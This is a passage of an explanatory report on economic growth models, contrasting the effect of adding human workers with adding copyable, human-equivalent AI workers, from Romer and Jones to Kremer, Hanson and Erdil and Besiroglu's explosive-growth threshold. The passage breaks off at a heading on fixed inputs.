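# Why adding human-level AI differs from adding people in economic growth models

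## How people enter models of economic growth

A growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to the things that produce it, such as workers, machines and technology, and describes how they change over time. Economists use these models to explain why output per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years, and to work out how a change in saving, population or research would affect that rate. People have two roles in these models. They make goods and services, and some of them look for better ways to do so.

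Economists have also put artificial intelligence into these equations. Trammell and Korinek (2020) survey this work in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and list outcomes that range from a fall in the growth rate to output that becomes infinite at a finite date. How the models treat ordinary people is a useful starting point for understanding what could cause such a wide spread.

### Making goods

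One line, the production function, covers the goods side of the standard model:

Y = A × K^(1−α) × L^α

Y is a year's output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, or how much the economy gets out of given workers and capital. The exponent α is the labour share, the fraction of output paid as wages when firms compete for workers. A common value is 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research group Epoch AI. That leaves 0.3 for the owners of capital, close to the roughly one third of output they have historically received in rich countries.

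If the numbers of workers and machines both double, output also doubles, because 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. The intuition is that a second factory with the same machines and the same kind of staff should produce as much as the first. Since there are also twice as many people, output per person stays the same.

If the number of workers doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 62%, and output per person falls by 19% because each worker has half as much equipment. As long as people keep investing a fixed fraction of output, the stock of machines catches up with the larger workforce and output per person returns to its earlier level. The equation leaves out land and minerals, which nobody can double. With those included, a larger workforce would leave each person somewhat poorer. Machines alone can't make people steadily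 richer either. Doubling K with the same workers adds only 23% to output, and each further doubling takes twice as many machines as the last, so lasting growth in output per person has to come from A.

### Why ideas are different

The economist Paul Romer received a Nobel Prize in 2018 for showing how A differs from capital and labor. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) starts from the observation that a design is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. A machine or an hour of work is rival, because whoever uses it keeps others from using it.

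His example is a firm that makes computer disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers but no more engineering, since both factories can use the same design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 200,000 of the better drives a year. That is three times the storage for twice the inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The production function above also has increasing returns, since doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by four.

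Romer treated human skill as a rival good. He pointed out that a person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. The skill is also lost when that person dies, whereas a blueprint can still be used after the engineer who drew it has died, and copying it costs almost nothing.

A larger population can raise income per person because ideas are non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computers. Equipping a million workers takes a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. Extra people don't raise income per person by making goods, but they can raise it by finding ideas, since a larger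 population can support more researchers.

### Finding ideas

Researchers enter through another equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology produced in a year. On the right, δ is a constant that sets the general productivity of research, and R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, for instance when two teams pursue the same discovery. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of new technology if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

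The last term, A^(1−β), describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and here two forces pull against each other. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls one of them "standing on shoulders": earlier knowledge makes today's researchers more effective. The other resembles fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each new catch takes longer. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes the balance easier to read:

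growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before. If β is above 1, the same amount of research produces less new technology in absolute terms as technology improves.

Romer's own model has β = 0, so the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, and doubling that number would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this did not fit the record of the industrialised economies, where the number of researchers had kept rising but the growth rate had not. He proposed a version with β above zero, now known as the semi-endogenous growth model.

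Its main result takes a few lines. On a steady path technology grows at a constant rate, so the right side of the last equation must be constant too. That requires R^λ to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Write g_R for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for the growth rate of technology. Then R^λ grows at λ × g_R and A^β grows at β × g_A, and setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The economy moves towards this path from either side. If technology grows faster than the formula allows, the difficulty of the problems (A^β) rises faster than research effort (R^λ), and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up. Because researchers cannot be a rising fraction of the population forever, g_R must eventually equal the growth rate of the population. The model is called semi-endogenous because growth comes from research done inside the model,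 but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which is set outside it. If the number of researchers stopped growing, discoveries would continue but the growth rate would fall towards zero.

### How much harder ideas get

The outcome now depends on the ratio λ/β, the returns to research. The usual source for its value is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of technology with the growth of research effort in the US economy as a whole and in several individual industries.

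*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) measures technology in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It measures research effort by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives something like a number of researchers. From the 1930s to 2015, research effort rose many times over, while productivity growth stayed level or declined. If λ = 1, β is roughly the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. This gives a β of about 3.1 and a λ/β of about 0.32.

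The value assumed for λ does not change the estimated returns to research, because the data determine only the ratio λ/β. Research effort that grows about three times as fast as technology is compatible with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, or with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55, and the returns are 0.32 in both cases. The choice of wage series matters more. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and the graduate wage would then understate what a researcher of constant quality costs and overstate how many researchers the spending paid for. When Bloom and colleagues let the wage grow one percentage point a year faster, β fell to 2.5, and when they used output per person instead of the wage, it was 2.6. With λ = 1, either figure would put λ/β close to 0.4.

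β varies far more than that between single technologies. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by a stable 35% a year for decades, but doubling it took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as in the early 1970s. The implied β is still only about 0.2, because density grew so much over that time. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7. The estimate of 3.1 for the United States is thus an average over fields with very different returns to research, and it would be a poor guide to an economy that put most of its researchers into one of them.

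Newer research disputes what the decline means. Bloom and colleagues infer how hard ideas are to find from productivity growth, without counting ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents as a proxy for ideas, covering all US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over that period. For a given firm, 1% more research spending went with about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more towards the end. The part of firms' growth that their own patents did not account for declined. Possible causes include regulation, market structure and weaker spillovers from one firm's ideas to another's productivity.

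Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, so this does not settle the matter. The figure of 0.32 still describes how much growth the United States got for its additional research. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the figure depends partly on the economy around the laboratories, so it should be applied cautiously to a very different economy.

### Level effects, growth effects and explosive growth

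Suppose λ = 1, β = 3.1, and the number of researchers doubles once and then grows at its old rate. Technology at first grows twice as fast, but the extra discoveries make the next ones harder to find, and growth falls back to its former rate. Technology ends up 2^0.32 = 1.25 times as high as otherwise, and once investment has caught up, output per person is about 37% higher. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise in output with no lasting change in how fast it grows. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. Doubling the number of researchers would have a growth effect in Romer's model, but in Jones's model that requires a lasting increase in the *growth rate* of research effort.

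A level effect can raise growth for a long time. Jones calculated that an economy whose technology grows at 2% a year takes 14 years to get halfway back to a steady rate of 1% if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2, the value for computer chips. In his rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in output per person. Nearly all the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people in research, more people in work and a better match of workers to jobs. These are level effects too, because each has a ceiling.

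Long-run growth in both models is exponential, meaning output grows by the same percentage every year. Some models of AI instead produce hyperbolic growth, where the percentage rises as output rises. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as dY/dt proportional to Y^c, with c greater than 1; if c is 1, growth is exponential. The four economies in the table start with an output of 100. In the hyperbolic one, c is 2, so the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

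| Year | Steady 3% growth | Level effect: 3%, plus a one-time 25% rise in the first decade | Growth effect: 4% from the start | Hyperbolic growth, starting at 3% | Growth rate of the hyperbolic economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 135 | 169 | 149 | 143 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 182 | 228 | 223 | 250 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 246 | 307 | 332 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33 | 269 | 336 | 374 | 10,000 | 300% |

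After ten years the hyperbolic economy is still smaller than both the economy with the one-time gain and the one growing at 4%. Four months into year 33, the equation gives infinite output. No real economy could produce that, and Trammell and Korinek suggest reading such results as a path an economy might follow until it reaches a limit, such as land or energy. Hyperbolic growth can also be slow. With c = 1.1 and the same start, the growth rate would take 300 years to reach 30%, and output would by then be ten billion times as large.

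That 30% is the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu count only growth above the highest output of any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster does not qualify. Explosive growth can be exponential, at a steady rate above 30% a year, and the hyperbolic economy in the table grows too slowly to count as explosive for most of its history.

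### Counting an AI system as a worker

To put AI into these equations, modellers often assume human-equivalent AI, meaning a system, or digital worker, that can do the work of one person. This report uses the full form of the assumption, which covers every task that people do for pay, including research and physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, count both human workers and AI systems in L, so one more digital worker adds one to L. In the same way, one more AI researcher would add one to R.

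The AI systems of late 2026 partly meet this assumption. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But they fail at many tasks that a human researcher would complete in an afternoon, and people still do nearly all of the world's physical work.

If we grant the assumption in full, the two equations do not distinguish a million digital workers from a million people. Yet when the additional workers are human, the semi-endogenous model gives a higher level of income and a long-run growth rate tied to population growth. When they are AI systems, Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models, including this one, generally predict explosive growth. Why do the same models give such different results?

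## What happens to growth when ordinary people are added

People added to an economy affect living standards mostly through the ideas that some of them find. The simplest case is a one-time doubling of the number of researchers.

### Doubling the researchers once

A one-time doubling, as in the previous section, eventually raises technology by 25% and output per person by 37%, and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The same equations give the time this takes. Suppose technology was growing by a steady 1% a year beforehand, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 as before. Write x for the level of technology compared with what it would have been without the doubling. The idea production function becomes

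growth rate of A = 1% × 2 / x^β

The growth rate starts at 2%, because x is 1 on the first day, and is back at 1% when x reaches 1.25.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of technology | Gain in technology | Gain in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% | 19% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 | 1.02% | 24% | 36% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 25% | 37% |

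The last column assumes that the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output goes into building more machines, which raise output further. Improving technology by a factor of x therefore raises output per person by a factor of x^(1/0.7), so a 25% improvement in technology raises output per person by 37%.

Nearly two thirds of the speed-up is gone after 20 years, although the economy keeps the technology it has gained. Each doubling of output per person in this way would take about 4.6 times as many researchers.

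### A hundred million immigrants

In an online discussion of AI and growth, one commenter guessed what would happen if 100 million highly skilled immigrants arrived at once and had only enough children to replace themselves. For the first two to five years, absorbing them would limit growth in output per person to 2.5–4% a year. Growth would then run at 4–6% for 10 to 20 years before slowly returning to about 2%. It would dip below trend for roughly a decade when the newcomers retired, then settle at its old rate of 1.8–2%. Energy supply, housing and zoning laws would constrain the economy during this time.

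These figures are a guess, and fairly high compared with what the equations imply. If trend growth is 2%, growth of 4–6% requires two to three times the usual research effort at the start, and more after that because the remaining problems get harder. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US labour force at 165 million, so 100 million more workers would enlarge it by about 60%. The guess would fit the United States only if the immigrants went into research far more often than other workers do, or were much more productive in other jobs. But the semi-endogenous model does predict the same pattern of a long period of faster growth followed by a return to the old rate.

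Real immigration gives some evidence on a much smaller scale. *The Immigration Impact on Population, Labor Productivity, Investments and TFP* (Basso, Mathur and Peri, 2026) covers the OECD countries, most of them rich, from 1990 to 2024. When immigrants from outside the OECD added 1% to a country's adult population, output per worker was about 1.2% higher within five years and 1.9% higher within ten. Most of the gain was associated with higher investment. Capital per worker rose by 2.9% over ten years, while the estimated gain in total factor productivity was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Highly educated immigrants accounted for most of the benefit. Output per worker showed no such gain when the native-born population grew.

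The production function alone would predict the opposite at first, since 1% more workers with the same machines means 0.3% less output per worker. Basso and colleagues suggest that newcomers make hiring easier for firms, which makes investment more attractive. They also warn against reading the results as cause and effect, and some immigrants probably choose countries where investment is already rising. I also wouldn't extend the estimates to 100 million people, because even the sudden inflows in the study averaged only 2% of the adult population over five years.

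### Output per person and output per human

Immigrants and digital workers affect average output per person differently even if they produce the same amount, because immigrants also count among the people who share the output. In the table, output starts at 1 and the workforce doubles. The AI case assumes that each digital worker can do every task a person can.

| | Total output | Output per person, if the newcomers are people | Output per human, if the newcomers are AI systems |
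|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Workforce doubles, capital fixed | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Capital has doubled too | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Technology has also risen by 25% | 2.75 | 1.37 | 2.75 |

The result in the third row holds only if the inflow stops. *Immigration and Economic Growth*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, points out that in the standard model of capital accumulation, a one-time inflow leaves long-run income per person unchanged, but a continuous inflow lowers it permanently. With a continuous inflow, the economy must spend part of its investment every year on equipping new arrivals, so machines per worker never fully catch up.

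Output per human is an average, so it can rise while wages fall. In this model a worker's wage is 0.7 × Y/L, where L includes the digital workers. The wage falls by 19% in the second row and returns to its starting level in the third, whether the newcomers are people or AI systems. Of the output of 2 in the third row, human workers receive 0.7, the owners of the AI systems 0.7 and the owners of other capital 0.6. The AI systems' owners would have to pay for electricity and replacement hardware out of their share. Human wages rise above their starting level only in the last row, when technology improves.

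The change of denominator cannot by itself produce explosive growth, because the 30% threshold refers to total output, which is the same in both cases. A single doubling of the workforce raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, whether the workers are people or AIs. Growth keeps accelerating only if higher output leads to more workers, who then raise output again.

### When more output meant more people

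Human populations may once have worked this way. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled the long era when food supply limited population. The model uses the production function from the previous section, with a fixed amount of land in place of capital. Output per person is then proportional to A / L^(1−α), where L is the population and 1−α is land's share of output.

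Kremer assumed that populations grew when output per person was above a certain level and shrank when it was below. Better farming therefore led to more people instead of richer ones. If land's share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a rate g × L, where g is research productivity per person. Together these give

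growth rate of L = g × L / (1−α)

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with c = 2, the same form as the hyperbolic economy in the previous section. Ideas increase the food supply, more food supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.

Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population going back a million years. The table gives some of his figures, with each growth rate averaged over the period up to the next date in his data. The last column is the growth rate divided by the population. This ratio would be constant if the equation held exactly.

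| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From AD 1 to 1980 the population grew 26-fold, while the last column stayed between 0.33% and 0.71%. The table omits some centuries when growth stopped or reversed, such as those of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Across all 37 periods in the data, each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth. The estimate was nearly the same when Kremer used only the periods after 200 BC.

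Ideas cross borders, so comparing modern countries would not test the theory. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented all over the world. He instead compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and presumably the most people at the start, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, mainland Australia third and Tasmania fourth, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

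This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. Under one set of assumptions, Kremer's equation predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, while the estimated density was 0.36.

### How far to trust the ancient data

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC, instead of to population. The model includes random shocks, so a plague or war in one century affects growth in later ones. In its projections from 2019, the median path reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman treats this as a sign that the economy is unstable, and doesn't expect output to become infinite.

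The curve fits poorly in two important places. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given what came before, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the curve implies.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth followed a long accelerating trend. He found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the evidence fits a one-time rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well.

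A small error can remove the early acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since one of the alternative data sets in Kremer's appendix has 300 million people in AD 1.

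Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may not predict acceleration if one of its parameters comes from recent data. When β is above zero in the research equation, population growth is proportional to L^(λ − β(1−α)), so it accelerates only if λ/β is greater than land's share of output. Kremer roughly estimated λ/β at 2, based on how fast technology and population had grown in modern times. Bloom and colleagues obtained 0.32 from research spending. That is just below a land share of one third, so growth would not accelerate, but it would if land's share were 0.1, a value Kremer also considers. Neither estimate comes from a farming society, so the model's prediction for ancient times is less certain than its fit to the data suggests.

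Roodman replied, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. He argued that the curve reaches infinity if the growth rate keeps rising with output, even if it doesn't double each time output does. He estimated that a doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. But he agreed that the data are bad and that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

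Both sides agree that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. It is still unclear whether the same loop had been running for thousands of years before that, and the population figures are probably too uncertain to settle the question.

### Why the loop stopped

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar population curve and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They presumably meant the date as a joke. But the world population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

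Kremer's explanation is that people became richer. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, output grew faster than population. Extra income had meant more surviving children when people were poor, but as incomes rose further, parents had fewer children, perhaps because time away from work meant losing more pay and because they spent more on each child's education. Davidson dates this shift to small families, known as the demographic transition, to around 1880 in the leading economies. World population growth kept rising for decades afterward because poorer countries made the shift later.

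Before the transition, higher output led to more people, so labour was an accumulable input. Afterwards this link ended, leaving only machines and technology as accumulable inputs. With the values used here, their feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. Suppose output rises by 10%, and spending on machines and research also rises by 10%. Because the exponent on machines is 0.3 and the returns to research are 0.32, output eventually rises by a further 6%. The next round adds less than 4%, and later increases keep shrinking towards zero.

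Research effort kept growing anyway, because countries educated more people and put a larger share of them into research, and this kept growth in output per person roughly constant. Davidson considers stagnation quite plausible as population growth declines, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. The decline is well under way in rich countries. In the 19 Western countries that Basso and colleagues examined most closely, the native-born working-age population was growing in the early 1990s but has been shrinking since 2010.

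Faster population growth would raise output growth, but only modestly. If researchers are a constant share of the population, total output on a steady path grows about 1.46 times as fast as population. Even the record population growth of 2.1% a year would support output growth of only about 3%, which Erdil and Besiroglu also give as the rough historical maximum. Growth of 30% would require the population to rise by more than 20% a year and double in less than four years, but raising and schooling a worker takes around two decades. Davidson's case for explosive growth rests on AI systems restoring the link between higher output and more workers, since an economy could use its output to build more of them.

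## Copying: workers that can be bought with output

"Copying" covers two abilities, duplicating a worker cheaply and using the output of existing duplicates to buy more. An economy with only the first ability would get a one-time inflow of workers. As with immigration, output would rise and the growth rate would later return to its old level. Copying can change long-run growth only if the duplicates earn enough to pay for further duplicates.

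### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in, and two identical people walk out, with the same skills and memories. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year, and making one duplicate takes 10 units. The 100 people also have five new ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year there are 110 people, and each produces 1.05 units.

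The last column of the table continues this example, assuming that the number of ideas rises with the number of people. The other two columns leave out parts of the process.

| Year | Output if the machine doubles the population once and then breaks, with no new ideas | Output if people keep buying duplicates, with no new ideas | Output if people keep buying duplicates and having ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
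| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 161 | 229 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 839 |
| 15 | 200 | 418 | 15,800 |
| 20 | 200 | 673 | 3 × 10^15 |

After ten years, the economy that started with 100 free duplicates is smaller than both economies that buy them. Buying duplicates without any new ideas gives steady growth of 10% a year, because a duplicate costs ten times what it produces in a year. If it cost 100 units of output instead of 10, growth would be 1% a year. Cheap copying therefore matters mainly because it determines how quickly output can be turned into duplicates that produce more output.

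The example is deliberately simplified. It assumes that people spend their whole output on duplicates, leaving nothing for food, and that the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first. Karnofsky acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find. He considers the link from more output to more people crucial, since standard growth models already include the links from people to ideas and from ideas to output. When he let the population grow at a fixed exponential rate instead, his spreadsheet simulated about 1,000 years without the numbers becoming too large for it.

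AI systems could restore this link. Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs computing hardware, so hardware makes up most of the price of another digital worker. People can use output to build more hardware, which makes labour an accumulable input, one whose stock grows when people invest output in it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. An economy has a feedback loop when more output pays for more inputs, which then produce more output.

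Investment in artificial workers also has to be financed from savings. Edhan and Hellman point out that human workers' savings may finance part of the early investment in automation, while automation may shrink the wages those savings come from. They use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of machines and artificial labour can finance further automation without workers' savings. Before then, automating too fast could reduce the savings that fund it.

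### Why accumulable labour changes the arithmetic

Adding machines alone can't sustain growth while the number of workers is fixed, because each doubling of machines adds only 23% to output. If people save a fixed fraction of output and can spend it on workers as well as machines, they can double the number of each. Output and savings then double too, so the next doubling is as easy to afford as the last, and growth can continue at a constant rate without any improvement in technology.

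In the simplest version from Trammell and Korinek, machines do all the work and can build more machines. The growth rate is the fraction of output saved multiplied by the ratio of a machine's yearly output to its cost. If each machine produces output worth half its cost in a year and people save 20% of output, the economy grows by 10% a year.

### Hanson's early estimate

The economist Robin Hanson made an estimate of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He divides the inputs to production into labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education, and gives them exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5 in the production function. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose this to keep the estimate conservative.

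He also assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1%, and that the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Machines that can replace human workers are possible from the start but too expensive to use. Once they become cheap enough, investors buy as many as are profitable, and the exponent on labour joins the exponent on computers. Growth before and after the change is then

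before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The numerator of each fraction adds up the improvements from outside the loop, namely better general technology, more people and cheaper computers. The denominator is what remains after subtracting the exponents on everything that output can buy. A smaller denominator means that more of each gain feeds back into further growth. The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

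Most of this increase depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant after the change, the same formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, which is no faster than before. Because Hanson assumed diminishing returns, labour that can be accumulated amplifies the growth from outside improvements but can't sustain growth without them.

Human wages rise with output per person until machines start replacing workers. After that, an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Hanson notes that people could still become much richer on average if they kept a constant fraction of the capital. The number of machine workers would grow faster than output, doubling about every ten months, so output per worker, counting both humans and machines, would fall quickly.

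Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate existed. His paper cites his own extrapolation of economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to doubling times of one to two years. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes more than two decades to double.

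### What a digital worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu drop the diminishing returns and the falling computer prices. In the first of their two models, technology doesn't improve. Human and digital workers are interchangeable, a new digital worker costs c dollars, and people save a fraction s of output.

Write W for the total value of machines and digital workers, so that W = K + c × L. The economy grows fastest when people divide their investment in proportion to the two exponents, with a fraction α going to digital workers and the rest to machines. In the long run, L is then αW/c and K is (1−α)W. Human workers drop out because their number is fixed and eventually becomes negligible. Putting both into the production function gives

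Y = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(−α) × W

Output is proportional to W, which is what constant returns mean here. If we ignore wear, W increases by s × Y each year. Dividing that by W gives the growth rate:

growth = s × A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(−α)

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate A from US data for 2019: $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million people in work. With α = 0.7, A is about 2,337 and growth is about 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7). Setting this to at least 30% gives their threshold for explosive growth:

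c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

| Cost of a digital worker | Growth if people save 20% of output | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $6,000 | 57% | 11% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 4% |

Firms would start buying digital workers at much higher prices than these. On the same US figures, one more worker adds about $78,000 of output a year and ordinary capital returns 8.6%, so a digital worker is the better investment at any price below about $900,000, again ignoring wear. But at that price the formula gives growth of less than 2% a year. Digital workers could therefore be profitable enough to replace people while growth stayed far from explosive.

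Firms might reach that point even if digital workers never got cheaper. Trammell and Korinek note that ordinary technological progress raises wages, so a machine that can do all human work at a fixed price will eventually become worth building.

### The $15,000 estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu base the cost of a digital worker on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. They estimate that a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations in 2023, so a digital worker would cost $15,000. At that cost, people would need to save 20% of output for explosive growth, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past and much less than some East Asian countries have.

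The model requires the cost of buying a digital worker, but this figure is closer to the cost of running one for a year. The estimate assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, priced at $30,000 and used at 40% of its top speed. One brain's worth of computing takes about 0.63 of a chip, or $19,000 of hardware. The correction raises the required saving rate only from 20% to 23%.

Assumptions about how much computing power a digital worker needs and how often machines must be replaced matter more. At Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, if 30% of the stock of machines and digital workers needed replacing every year, the required saving rate would double to 40%.

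Their estimate of $15,000 per digital worker also leaves out robot bodies, so it applies only to work done on a computer. They cite a cost of around $100,000 per industrial robot. If every digital worker needed one, the cost would be $115,000 per worker and the required saving rate would be 83%. Many jobs need no body, though, and mass production would probably make robots cheaper.

### Hardware prices since 2023

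Chips have improved faster than Erdil and Besiroglu expected. They relied on a trend in which the price of computing halved every 2.5 years. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which halves the price every 1.7 years. Over the whole period, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. That would reduce the $15,000 to $6,000 and raise growth with a 20% saving rate from 30% to 57% a year. These figures use the chips' theoretical top speed, so the improvement in practice may differ.

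The cost of renting a given chip, by contrast, has risen. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI services surged. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 0.63 of an H100 for a year at that price costs about $15,000, which happens to match the 2023 estimate.

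Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores how demand affects prices, and this effect would be very large in their model. A fifth of US output is $4 trillion, which at $15,000 each would buy 267 million digital workers in the first year. They estimated that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million of them. Buyers would bid up the price long before spending $4 trillion, and growth would at first depend on how quickly manufacturers could build more chip factories. The formula is therefore more useful for the long run than for the first few years.

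### Adding research

In their second model, Erdil and Besiroglu also let output pay for research. When workers are human, the exponent on machines (0.3) and the returns to research (0.32) add up to only 0.62, so the feedback in today's economy dies out.

If output can buy workers too, a 10% rise in output pays for 10% more machines and 10% more workers, which raise output by a further 10%. The extra research eventually raises technology by another 3.2%. The sum is now 1 + 0.32 = 1.32, so an increase of 10% leads to one of 13.2%, then 17.4%, and growth accelerates. In general, growth is hyperbolic if

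λ/β + d > 1

where d is the combined exponent on all accumulable inputs except technology. If the sum is exactly 1, growth can be exponential.

A sum above 1 means that growth accelerates, though possibly slowly. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and d = 1, the growth rate eventually rises in proportion to Y^0.24. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 18%, compared with the 46% that Roodman estimated from historical data. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take about 120 years to reach 30%. It would pass 30% within this century only if it started from a much higher rate. The starting rate depends largely on how cheaply the economy can add digital workers, and research then accelerates growth from there.

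### Land and other fixed inputs

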